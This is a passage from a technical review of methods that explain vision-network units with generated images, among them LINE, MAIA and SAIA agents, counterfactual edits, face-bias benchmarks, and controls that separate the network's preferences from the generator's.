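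To find the near misses, a language model names a broader category that includes the concept, then lists five other members of that category. For each near miss, it writes two pairs of captions. One caption in each pair includes the concept but not the near miss, and the other includes the near miss but not the concept. SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, generates five images from each caption, giving 50 concept images and 50 controls. The score is again the share of concept-control image pairs in which the concept image activates the unit more strongly.

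For one unit in a version of CLIP, the guess was "nfl team merchandise", the near misses included tennis team merchandise, and the score was 0.984. This is much better evidence than the same score against photographs would be, because both sets of images are generated and both show sports merchandise. But the captions also differ in other ways. One NFL caption describes a collector's football helmet and one tennis caption describes a player in a sleek outfit, so a unit that detects helmets might also have scored well.

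The language model can also choose bad near misses. For "red sedans", it tended to give "cars" as the broader category. "Sedans of a particular color" would have been a better choice because it leads to blue sedans, which make the test harder. For "lines", the model might suggest "rectangles", which contain lines, so the correct guess would lose pairs it should win. Hoang and colleagues reduced both problems by putting worked examples in the prompt.

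Using near misses as controls shows when a guess is too narrow, but not when it is too broad. If the guess is "golden retrievers" but the unit responds equally to all dogs, pictures of golden retrievers will activate it more than pictures of other breeds only about half the time. Hoang and colleagues' own method described three output units of a classifier, for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads, as "sharks". With rays or whales as the controls, "sharks" would probably score well for all three. Detecting that the guess is too broad takes a separate test for each kind of shark.

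### Revising the guess: LINE

If a label scores poorly, the score can guide the choice of the next one. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) automated this loop. DEXTER also searches for prompt words that activate a unit, but it needs gradients, while LINE needs only the unit's activations.

LINE starts with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidate labels. It measures the unit's activation on 50 photographs of each class, keeps the five names with the highest activation and five random ones, and scores these ten again on generated images. In each of the ten rounds that follow, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is given the labels and their scores and proposes a new label. SDXL draws five images of it, and their average activation is the new label's score. After the last round, the language model proposes a summary of the three best labels, which LINE scores in the same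 way. LINE then gives the unit the label with the highest score.

This loop uses no control images. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose the average activation because AUC is often so close to 1 that it doesn't distinguish good labels from better ones.

For one unit of a ResNet50 trained to recognise places, the best starting labels were "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the second round, the language model generated "flat surface", which scored 0.11, and in the third "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. Every later label scored much lower, including "weighted axis" at 0.16 and the final summary, "table-based exercise", at 0.66.

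The label "weightlifting" doesn't explain the pool table. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the language model tends to focus on the best label so far and may miss other things that activate the unit. The unit may instead respond to indoor recreation rooms, which would be natural for a network trained on places to detect. SDXL would probably draw either a pool table or a weightlifter in such a room. The search didn't include the name of a room or weightlifting outdoors, so its scores don't rule this out.

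In another network trained on places, LINE's two best labels for one unit were "cab" and "rapeseed". CLIP-Dissect labelled the same unit "yellow", and INVERT labelled it "bus". The obvious common factor is the colour yellow. When CoSy tested these labels on new images, "yellow" had an AUC of 0.84 and "cab" only 0.57, although SDXL generated the images for both LINE and CoSy. LINE's five cabs may have happened to be yellow taxis, but a cab can also be a black taxi or the front of a lorry. Five images is a small sample, particularly when LINE picks the highest-scoring label from a list of about twenty.

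### How much the revisions help

Zaigrajew and colleagues ran CoSy on 100 units from each of six networks. They were concerned that LINE could do well simply because both LINE and CoSy use generated images, and they noted that neither of CoSy's scores passes all the sanity checks that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng proposed in 2025, so they also evaluated labels on photographs. They used SigLIP, a network that matches images with text, to estimate how well each photograph fitted a unit's label, then correlated these estimates with the unit's activations.

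| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE with SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| Best starting label, no revisions | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |

LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect is partly due to the two methods' different vocabularies. Kopf and colleagues had added the dataset's class names to CLIP-Dissect's word list, and Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them, although LINE starts from the ImageNet class names. For the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 with the class names and 0.87 without them, on different random samples of units. LINE scored 0.97. For ViT-B/16, CLIP-Dissect scored only 0.78 even with the class names, while LINE scored 0.94, so LINE's advantage looks real for that network.

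The correlations are all very low, which is partly unavoidable because most labels describe something that appears in few photographs. Suppose a label applies to one photograph in a thousand, as an ImageNet class name does, and raises the unit's activation by 3.7 standard deviations. Even a perfect record of which photographs contain it would correlate with the activation at only about 0.12. SigLIP's errors lower the correlation further. Still, a label with an AUC of 0.95 on generated images can be of very little use for predicting how the unit responds to most photographs.

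The third row of the table is the more problematic result for LINE. Revising the labels raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but hardly changed the correlation. For the two transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv3, the unrevised labels had slightly higher correlations than the revised ones. LINE selects labels for their effect on generated images, so it makes sense that the improvement appears mainly on those images. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that a different score inside the loop might give better labels in practice.

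### Which generator draws the pictures

When LINE used FLUX.1 [dev], a text-to-image model from 2024, instead of SDXL, its AUC fell by 0.02 and its MAD by 0.3, while the correlation on photographs stayed about the same. CoSy still used SDXL for its test images, so the small drop suggests that labels have an advantage when the same generator makes the images for both the search and the test. LINE with FLUX still beat the other methods on both AUC and MAD.

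Zaigrajew and colleagues also compared the highest activations that LINE reached with each generator on 100 units of a ResNet50. SDXL and FLUX didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.80). SDXL reached higher activations than Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, but the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.04).

These averages don't show whether a given unit gets the same label from both generators. The results for individual networks suggest that many labels changed. With FLUX, the correlation rose from 0.057 to 0.066 for the ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and fell from 0.081 to 0.065 for the ResNet50. Testing each label again with a second generator would be more informative than comparing averages.

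The generators in this work are fairly old. LINE uses SDXL by default because FLUX needs more memory and time, and Ferrando and colleagues use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which dates from 2024. Newer generators may follow prompts more closely, but the comparison in *LINE* doesn't include any.

### Agents that design their own experiments

LINE repeats one kind of experiment, while an agent such as MAIA can choose among several. MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a language model that can view images and write short programs to run experiments on a unit.

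*AnyBottle* (2026) uses the agent MAIA to label units and lists its tools. MAIA can look at the photographs that activate the unit most, generate images from text, edit images, and measure the unit's activation on any of them, including where in the image it occurs. It has to give its conclusion after 25 rounds. The instructions recommend small experiments of one to three prompts or edits. Each step then takes little compute, but one to three images provide little information about a background that the generator adds nine times out of ten.

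Describing many units can still be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o at a cost of about $65 for 100 units of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. These totals include second attempts for the roughly 10 ResNet units and 20 transformer units that had no description after the first run. The open models it tried worked badly, often because they couldn't write programs that ran. A year later, *AnyBottle* included a shorter set of instructions for models that run locally.

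*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a successor to MAIA built to find out what else a network relies on when it recognises an object. MAIA stops once it has reached a conclusion, but SAIA tests its conclusion first. SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a separate copy of the same model writes prompts for two sets of images, which FLUX.1 [dev] generates. Both sets show the object, but only one includes the attribute that the network supposedly relies on. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA studies the results and looks for a better explanation.

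In one run, SAIA concluded that a network recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. The highest-scoring test images showed a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA revised the explanation. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and the maximum is ten.

These are good controls because the same generator draws both sets and both contain the object, so neither the generator nor the object's presence can easily explain a difference in scores. But the agent keeps testing conclusions until one passes, which makes the final pass weaker evidence. If each wrong conclusion has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of four passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and for ten it is 65%. Testing the agent's final answer once more on new images would reduce this problem.

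### Models with a preference built in

To test whether SAIA finds the right answer, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known preferences of 18 types, such as colour, material and background. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for the attribute. For example, a model built to score birds highest on a beach would give a low random score to a picture without a bird, the detector's full score to a bird on a beach, and a reduced score to a bird anywhere else. The researchers can adjust the size of the reduction.

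Some of the preferences are deliberately strange. One model recognises suits but responds more strongly when a woman is wearing one. The strangeness matters because a language model has read a lot about the usual biases of vision networks and could name many of them without running any experiments.

SAIA's conclusions improved with more rounds of testing and revision, and it did better than agents that didn't revise. This is good evidence that revising helps, and stronger evidence than a higher CoSy score would be, because the right answers are known.

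The constructed models are easier than real units in one respect. A researcher described each preference in words and a detector can recognise it, so the correct answer can always be put in the form the agent uses, which isn't true of every real unit. Many real units also react to traces left by a generator, but the constructed models may not, so success on them doesn't show that the agent would notice such a reaction.

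Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to two widely used networks. It found that CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms, which is arguably reasonable, since little else in a picture identifies a teacher. It also found that YOLOv8, trained here to detect objects for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This would be more worrying, because people also cross the road in other places. But generated pictures with and without a crosswalk may also differ in the distance to the pedestrian, the camera angle and how much of the body is visible, all of which could affect detection. Removing the crosswalk from a picture and leaving the pedestrian unchanged would be a more convincing test.

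## Changing one attribute at a time

A counterfactual edit changes one attribute of an image and should leave the rest as it was. For example, a researcher might erase the crosswalk from a picture without touching the pedestrian, and measure the unit's activation before and after. If nothing else changed, the difference is the crosswalk's effect on the unit in that picture.

### Why pairs are better than sets

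Two separate sets of images, one with the attribute and one without, also differ in many other ways, and a researcher has to hope that these differences average out. Most of them are absent from a pair of images in which only the attribute was changed. Suppose activations vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 1, mostly because of background and viewpoint, and a crosswalk adds 0.3. With separate sets, each set needs 200 images for the difference to be three times its standard error. With pairs whose activations correlate at 0.95, ten pairs are enough. The traces that a generator leaves also largely cancel if it made both images.

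Comparing pairs of images doesn't remove a consistent side effect of the edit. If erasing the crosswalk also tends to move the pedestrian closer, more pairs only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of both changes. Such side effects are common because generators learn from photographs in which attributes occur together. Editing a real photograph can introduce further differences because the generator must first reproduce it, and the copy is rarely exact.

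### Moving one coordinate of a GAN

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which changes one number at a time inside an image generator to find attributes that affect a classifier. The generator is based on StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts the latent code into a list of numbers called style coordinates, many of which control a single visible property. An encoder turns photographs into latent codes, so StylEx can also edit real images.

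An ordinary generator may never produce the details that a classifier uses, so Lang and colleagues included the classifier in the generator's training. The generator receives the classifier's output for a photograph along with the code, and training penalises it if the classifier responds differently to the reconstruction than to the photograph.

The search then raises and lowers each coordinate on a collection of images and records the average change in the class score. It keeps the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the images it strongly affected, and repeats the search on the rest. The table gives the share of 1,000 images for which changing at most ten coordinates reversed the classifier's decision.

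| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The ordinary generator drew only healthy retinas, which explains the 0%. The 100% is harder to interpret. The generator may have learned to draw signs of disease, and the main attributes did match known signs. But training also rewards any pattern that produces the right classifier output, including patterns people can't see.

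StylEx holds the other coordinates fixed, but that doesn't guarantee that the other attributes stay the same. To check whether each coordinate had a clear meaning, Lang and colleagues showed people two animations of one coordinate and asked which of two others matched. Participants were right 92% to 98% of the time. Other participants described each change in up to four words, and all of them mentioned glasses for the age classifier's top coordinate. But the researchers had asked only for the most prominent change, so a coordinate that added glasses and also greyed the hair slightly would have passed this test.

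### Guided edits of photographs

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) edits photographs with a diffusion model. Its method, DVCE, adds noise to a photograph up to the halfway point of the usual process and then removes it, so the broad layout tends to survive. At each step, one gradient moves the image towards a chosen class and another pulls it back towards the photograph. The second gradient is based on the sum of the absolute pixel differences, which favours a few large changes over many small ones. Nothing in the image is strictly fixed, and in a study with 20 participants only 45.0% of the edits counted as subtle.

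Following most classifiers' gradients changes an image in ways that people can hardly see. DVCE therefore also uses a second classifier, trained to resist tiny pixel changes, whose gradients produce recognisable parts of objects. It takes the second classifier's gradient and, if necessary, rotates it to within 30 degrees of the target classifier's gradient. A step of one unit at exactly 30 degrees moves 0.87 units along the target's gradient and 0.5 units at right angles to it, and the sideways part comes from the second classifier.

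In one trial, the target's gradient alone barely changed the picture, so much of the visible change may come from the helper. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) found that the two gradients were more than 60 degrees apart in 97.73% of cases, so DVCE almost always has to change the direction of the helper's gradient. They conclude that one can't attribute the edits to the target classifier alone. The user study doesn't resolve this objection, because its classifier was itself robust and needed no helper.

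DiG-IN, a later method from Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), needs no helper. It adjusts the starting noise and the numerical form of the prompt until the finished image gets a high class score. A segmentation model marks the object with a mask *S*, which is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The search then subtracts a penalty:

penalty = Σ (1 − *S*) · (new pixel − old pixel)²

DiG-IN penalizes changes to the background but lets the object change freely. Participants judged that 89.1% of its edits changed mainly the object, against 73.8% for DVCE. But the classifier alone doesn't determine what the new object looks like. To turn a dog into a cat, DiG-IN first swaps the words in the prompt, so the search starts from a cat generated by Stable Diffusion.

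The researchers reverse the mask for a neuron that may respond to the background, so that the object stays fixed. One neuron seemed to contribute to the class "fiddler crab" without detecting crabs. Raising its activation in a photograph of a crab added sand, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly.

In another test, Augustin and colleagues started from photographs of a fireboat and an alligator and maximised a direction associated with "great white shark". The water surface changed and no shark appeared, but the classifier predicted "great white shark". This is strong evidence that the classifier can predict this class without a shark in the image, but weaker evidence about which property of the water matters, because the mask lets the background's colour, texture and lighting change together.

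### Edits through text

In *LANCE* (2023), a language model alters the description of a real photograph, and a diffusion model redraws the photograph to match. For example, the new description might put a dog on a beach instead of a lawn. To preserve the rest of the photograph, LANCE uses null-text inversion, which finds starting noise that leads back to the original and then tunes the diffusion model's empty prompt at every step until the copy is close.

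The researcher knows which words changed, and because the altered text guides the edit, the image is less likely to contain patterns tailored to the network under study. But more of the image then depends on the generator, because a description omits most of what a photograph contains and the unchanged words don't preserve those details. DiG-IN starts with a similar text edit, and Augustin and colleagues report that this edit alone changes more than necessary.

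### Exaggerating what a photograph contains

Feature accentuation needs no generator. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start activation maximisation from a photograph instead of from noise, using the Fourier representation and random crops of different sizes. The search maximises

*s*(*x*) − *λ*‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)‖

where *x*₀ is the photograph, *f* gives the activity of a layer inside the network and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. Penalising pixel differences instead gave faint patterns across the whole picture, and using a late layer gave distortions. An early layer confined the changes to areas that already mattered to the unit.

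Hamblin and colleagues tested whether the network processed accentuated images normally by comparing the activity in each layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. Ordinary feature visualisations correlated poorly with the photographs. Accentuated images correlated with the photographs even better, on average, than the photographs did with each other. The method itself produces some of this agreement, because the search starts from a photograph and the penalty keeps one layer's activity close to the activity that photograph caused.

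Accentuation can also add features that the original photograph lacks. "School bus" was among the classes that a photograph of an iguana inhibited most, yet accentuating that class drew bus-like features onto the picture. The remedy is to hide changes outside the areas where the original photograph activated the unit, using a heatmap of that activation scaled against many other photographs.

In one test, people predicted which of two images would strongly activate a unit. They were right 58.4% of the time after seeing accentuated images, 55.9% after seeing top photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. Hamblin and colleagues report a significant advantage (*p* = 0.021), but the standard errors are about 5 percentage points, so the gain over photographs looks uncertain.

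### Matched faces and human ratings

The most thorough treatment of side effects comes from research on gender classifiers, which measured errors instead of activations. An earlier study had found that commercial systems made more mistakes on dark-skinned women in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of portraits of politicians from Scandinavia and Africa. But almost no light-skinned women there have short hair, so hair length could explain part of the difference. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used generated faces to separate hair length from skin tone.

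They began with 5,000 random faces from StyleGAN2. People rated each face's gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and smile, and how fake it looked. A linear model then predicted each attribute from the latent code, which gave a direction in the code for that attribute. Moving along the direction for shorter hair also made faces look more masculine, so the researchers removed the part of it that affected the gender prediction. If *h* is the hair direction and *g* is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected direction is

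*v* = *h* − (*h · g*) *g*

They did the same for the other attributes. Moving along *v* leaves the linear model's gender prediction unchanged, but the face can still change in ways the model doesn't capture.

Next, they generated 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. People rated all the faces too, because the generator's settings were unreliable. In one case the generator was set to produce a woman's face, but the raters saw a man. With five ratings per attribute, the two rounds came to 520,000 ratings, at 1.2 cents each.

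The researchers removed faces that looked fake or didn't clearly fit a category, leaving 5,713, and then removed children and teenagers, leaving 5,335. Many sets of eight must have lost faces this way, so the final comparisons were between groups of similar faces instead of strict pairs.

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers, each on a different collection of photographs. On PPB, both made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the generated faces, both made more mistakes on women than on men, especially women with short hair, but skin tone had no consistent effect.

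A logistic regression then used the ratings to adjust for side effects. It predicted the classifier's error from 17 yes-or-no variables describing the face, and each coefficient estimated the effect of one attribute with the other rated attributes held constant. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

Lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard as well, which may be why longer hair didn't lead to more mistakes on men. The regression could adjust for beards because people had rated facial hair. But changing a dark-skinned man into a woman also tended to add earrings, which the researchers noticed only after collecting the ratings. A classifier might use earrings to recognise women, so these pictures may understate its error rate on dark-skinned women. The conclusion that skin tone hardly matters is therefore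 less certain than the regression suggests. It also applies only to the two classifiers the researchers trained, because they didn't test the commercial systems on the generated faces.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended the approach to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. It used 48,000 pairs of generated faces and 555,000 human annotations to test three public models. People had to judge identity as well as individual attributes, because a generated face has no true identity.

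### Working out an adjustment

Suppose an edit that lengthens hair raises a unit's activation by 0.30 on average, but annotators find that it also adds a beard in 60% of the pairs. In other pairs, where only a beard appears, the activation rises by 0.25. The beard then explains 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 of the increase, and the adjustment attributes the remaining 0.15 to the hair.

This assumes that the effects are additive, meaning that a beard raises the activation by the same amount whether or not the hair also gets longer. If the two attributes interact, the answer can be very different.

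| Increase from a beard when the hair is also longer | Explained by the beard | Left for the hair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, the same as alone | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.45, because the unit prefers the combination | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0, because longer hair already saturates the unit | 0 | 0.30 |

Splitting the pairs by whether the generator added a beard partially checks the adjustment. If the effects of hair and beard are additive, the activation should rise by 0.15 in the pairs without an added beard and by 0.40 in the pairs with one. If it rises by 0.30 in both groups, the beard makes no difference once the hair is longer, and the adjustment was wrong. The check is only partial because the generator may add beards mainly to certain faces, and longer hair could affect the activation differently for those faces even without a beard.

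Balakrishnan and colleagues found interactions. The combined effect of hair length and skin tone on errors wasn't the sum of their separate effects, and the gap between men and women was different for children and older people. Logistic regression has the same problem because it also adds effects together, on the log-odds scale.

The adjustment also requires the annotations to cover every side effect that matters, which they didn't for earrings. And it shouldn't correct for real consequences of the attribute under study. For example, making a face look older also turns the hair grey, so adjusting for grey hair removes part of the effect of age.

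### Measuring unintended changes

Papers from 2025 and 2026 measure side effects in several ways, each of which can miss some. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) includes a null edit, which converts a photograph to noise and back without changing any attribute, so any difference between the result and the photograph comes from the procedure. A null edit reveals little about side effects caused by changing an attribute, such as a beard that appears only when the hair gets longer.

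One can also count the attributes that changed, as *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) does. Counting them automatically requires detectors that recognise each attribute separately. A detector trained on ordinary photographs may confuse hair length with gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues used human ratings to avoid such errors.

The measures in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) include pixel distance, whether a face-recognition network still recognises the person, and how often a face detector fails. Adding an earring could easily score well on all three, since it changes few pixels and leaves the face recognisable.

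A model can discard most of the original image and still score well. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) reports a model that gave similar outputs for many different inputs. The outputs had the requested attribute and were about as far from the originals in perceptual distance as proper edits, so the problem didn't show up in either of the usual scores.

For brain scans, the same paper changes the size of the fluid-filled ventricles and then restores the original size. This test should expose a model that has discarded the details of the individual brain, but it could still miss a side effect that disappears when the edit is reversed.

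Medical images are a useful case because experts can judge changes that automatic measures miss. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images made with classifier-guided diffusion, ophthalmologists could hardly tell the edited images from real ones, and the study concluded that the edits contained clinically meaningful information. But an edited image can look real even if more than one attribute changed, so realism doesn't show that the edit isolated a single attribute.

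*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) therefore includes a direct question about unintended changes. Two readers, who didn't know which method had made each image, assessed 240 requested edits covering six findings. An edit counts as valid only if the method produced a usable image, made the requested change, changed nothing else and left no serious artefacts. This standard is demanding, because a method that met each of the four conditions 90% of the time, independently of the others, would produce valid edits only 66% of the time.

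The paper also points out that a method can get a perfect score by accident. If the method can edit only inside a mask, and the evaluation measures changes only outside the same mask, the error is zero by construction. Using an independent mask for the evaluation, or having readers look at the whole image, would avoid this.

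## Controls that separate the network from the generator

A researcher can apply the idea behind a counterfactual edit to a whole experiment by changing either the network or the generator, keeping the other fixed, and seeing whether the pictures change. Photographs then provide a test that needs no generator. It makes sense to check first whether the generator can draw the feature in question, because the other controls are hard to interpret if it can't.

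### Can the generator draw it?

If the suspected concept has a name, the researcher can prompt the generator for it and check whether it appears in the images. To test vision-language models for social bias, *VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the text-to-image model FLUX to draw people of different ages, nationalities, religions and occupations doing everyday things. Two graduate students checked 1,200 of the images. One found the requested identity in 1,084 and the other in 1,103, so FLUX mostly followed the prompts.

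The students also recorded how they had recognised the identity. In about 900 images they relied partly on objects in the picture, and in more than 500 on the background. A model's response to such an image may also depend on the objects or the background. Checking that a concept is present therefore finds images where the generator left it out, but other content the generator added goes unnoticed unless someone lists it.

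A feature without a name needs a different check, in which the researcher searches for the latent codes whose images come closest to a set of photographs, then compares the images with the photographs. When Wang and Ponce did this, the fc6 generator reconstructed photographs much more faithfully than BigGAN, which tended to draw an object whatever the photograph showed. Yet BigGAN's ordinary output is far more realistic, scoring about 10 on a standard measure of distance from ImageNet photographs, compared with about 197 for the fc6 generator. Realistic output therefore doesn't show that a generator can draw a wide range of things.

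In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) used a similar test, which they call a recovery check, on methods that translate brain activity into features and then use a generator to turn the features into a picture of what the person saw. They gave each generator the true features of the target image instead of features translated from brain activity. Two methods built on text-to-image diffusion models returned pictures with the right kind of content but a different appearance. An older method, iCNN, which adjusts an image until its features match the target's, came close to the original. If a generator can't recover an image from its true features, better brain data won't enable it to do so.

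A researcher can also compare a unit's activation on photographs with its activation on the generator's reconstructions of them. Suppose 50 photographs activate the unit at 8 on average. If the reconstructions average 7, the generator preserves most of what activates the unit. If they average 1.5, it has lost something the unit responds to, and a search for images that activate the unit will probably miss it when using this generator. The search for each reconstruction's code should match the photograph's pixels, not the unit's activation, because otherwise it may restore the activation with patterns people can't see.

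Even a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good search, as the generators for CaffeNet's convolutional layers showed.

### Same generator, different network

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether the coherent shapes, natural colours and sharp textures in their generated images came from the classifier or from the fc6 generator. They trained three new networks of CaffeNet's design, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For the first network, they cut the altered photographs into quarters and shuffled the quarters. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They used the same generator for all three networks, and it had not been trained on altered photographs.

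The pictures for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects, while those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. If the generator alone had supplied the shapes, colours and sharpness, the two sets of pictures would have looked alike. The units for both groups of classes belonged to the same network, so a difference in design or length of training can't explain the result.

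These three tests are good evidence that the search can overrule the generator's preference for normal-looking pictures, but they don't show whether the grass around a lawn mower comes from the network or the generator. Cutting up, recolouring or blurring a photograph of a mower on grass doesn't remove the grass, so a generator that added grass to every mower could have passed all three. A better test for grass would be to train a network on mowers photographed on concrete and see whether the grass disappears from the generated pictures.

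The alterations may also have been unusually easy to reveal in generated images. Training the network to distinguish ordinary photographs from altered ones made its units for altered classes respond strongly to the alteration itself. A weaker preference might not overcome the generator's biases.

Nguyen and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and tested only output units. A blind version would be easy to run by mixing the pictures, asking people to sort them into ordinary and altered, and comparing their accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing. The generator had also learned to invert CaffeNet's features, and all three networks shared CaffeNet's design. A different generator would need its own test. BigGAN, for instance, might be unable to generate a cut-up object no matter how strongly a unit responded to one.

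In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues investigated why only some of their pictures showed the whole object in a typical, or "canonical", view. The pictures for classes such as table lamp did, while others showed patches of fur or a bus at the edge of the frame. Either the generator couldn't draw the whole object, or the whole object didn't activate the unit much more than a partial view did.

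In one control, researchers took five classes whose generated pictures were non-canonical: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. They moved the canonical photographs of each into a new class, added modified copies to bring every class up to about 1,300 images, and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The pictures generated for the new classes were canonical, including a whole school bus with wheels and windows. Those for the classes with the remaining photographs were much like the earlier ones. So the generator could draw a whole bus, and the original unit had apparently learned from photographs in which whole buses were rare.

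The shares of canonical photographs in the original classes mostly fit this explanation:

| Pictures not canonical | Canonical photographs | Pictures often canonical | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

Cup and joystick are almost equal, so the share can't be the whole explanation. The new school bus class also started from very few photographs. If the original class had 1,300, only about 26 of them were canonical, and the new unit may have learned details specific to those photographs.

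The same generator produced poorer pictures for networks whose designs differed more from CaffeNet's. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 classify photographs more accurately than CaffeNet does, so their poorer pictures don't mean they have learned less. A network that recognises 101 human activities in video frames also gave less sharp pictures than the network trained on places. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its modified design or its different subject matter could be responsible, but the experiment changed both at once.

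The generator fails more clearly on faces. For most hidden units in CaffeNet, the generator's pictures and those from an older method without a trained generator indicated the same feature, and the generator's looked more realistic. Human and animal faces were the exception. When a method without a generator produces a face and the generator produces a blur for the same unit, the generator probably caused the blur.

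### A network with random weights

A more drastic change is to replace all the network's trained weights with random numbers, while keeping its design, the generator and the search. The random network has learned nothing about dogs or mowers, so if its pictures are as clear and varied as the trained network's, those qualities come from the generator or the search and aren't evidence about training.

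Guidance needs to have an equally strong effect in both searches. Random weights change the scale of the activations, so the same guidance strength can have a much larger or smaller effect. One remedy is to adjust the strength until the activation rises by the same number of standard deviations in both networks.

The result also depends on which weights are random. If the researcher randomises only the last layer, each of its units becomes a random mixture of features that the earlier layers have learned. Images of such mixtures often look meaningful even when they are made without a trained generator, so clear pictures wouldn't necessarily be due to the generator.

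A network with random weights can't show whether the grass in pictures generated for a mower unit comes from the trained network or the generator, because its units aren't trained to favour mowers and will produce hardly any mower pictures to compare. Comparing the two networks' pictures can show that training affected them, but not which parts it affected.

The nearest thing to such a control in Nguyen and colleagues' work is a series of pictures made every 10,000 steps during CaffeNet's training. The pictures started blurry and became clearer as accuracy improved over the first 200,000 steps. For "swimming trunks", the early pictures showed people against a blue sea, and by about 300,000 steps they showed the clothing itself. This is some of the better evidence that a unit can respond to context, because the generator didn't change. It could evidently draw trunks without the sea, so the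 sea in the early pictures probably reflected what the unit responded to at that stage. However, the evidence comes from only one unit, and the pictures were again judged by eye.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained two networks on 10% and 25% of the photographs. These networks classified all their own training images correctly but only 20.2% and 31.5% of new ones, against 57.4% for a well-trained network. The pictures generated for their units were worse but still recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that the generator isn't too closely tied to a well-trained network. It might equally mean that the generator can make a recognisable picture from a poorly trained unit. Testing a fully random network would help decide between these explanations, since even 20.2% is about 200 times better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

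### Same network, different generator

Wang and Ponce's experiment with two generators used neurons in monkeys, but its design would suit artificial units equally well. They recorded from electrodes in V1, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex. Images from the texture generator (fc6) and from BigGAN alternated within the same session, so a change in the monkey's attention or in the recording affected both. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and its score was the firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. Both searches used the algorithm CMA-ES, with a step size suited to each generator. Of 170 paired searches, 154 were usable.

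In V4, the texture search succeeded at 37 of 38 sites and the object search at 20. V4 thus falls between V1, where only textures worked, and the inferotemporal cortex, where the two searches did about equally well. An experimenter using only BigGAN would have failed at nearly half the V4 sites and might have attributed the failures to the neurons rather than the generator.

When both searches succeed, the researcher can look for what their pictures share. Wang and Ponce identified the local image features that best predicted the firing rate in each search, then correlated the results. The median correlation was 0.13 for two searches at the same site and 0.004 for searches at different sites. The difference is statistically clear, but the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.60 for the same site and from −0.43 to 0.52 for different sites. A resemblance between two pictures from one site could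 therefore easily be due to chance.

In the same comparison on artificial networks, the texture generator reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer tested. This was true even in the last layer, where each unit stands for a category of object, so these units did not respond most to BigGAN's realistic objects.

Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators to avoid overinterpreting the biases of any one. They acknowledge that their two generators differ in design, training and internal features, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

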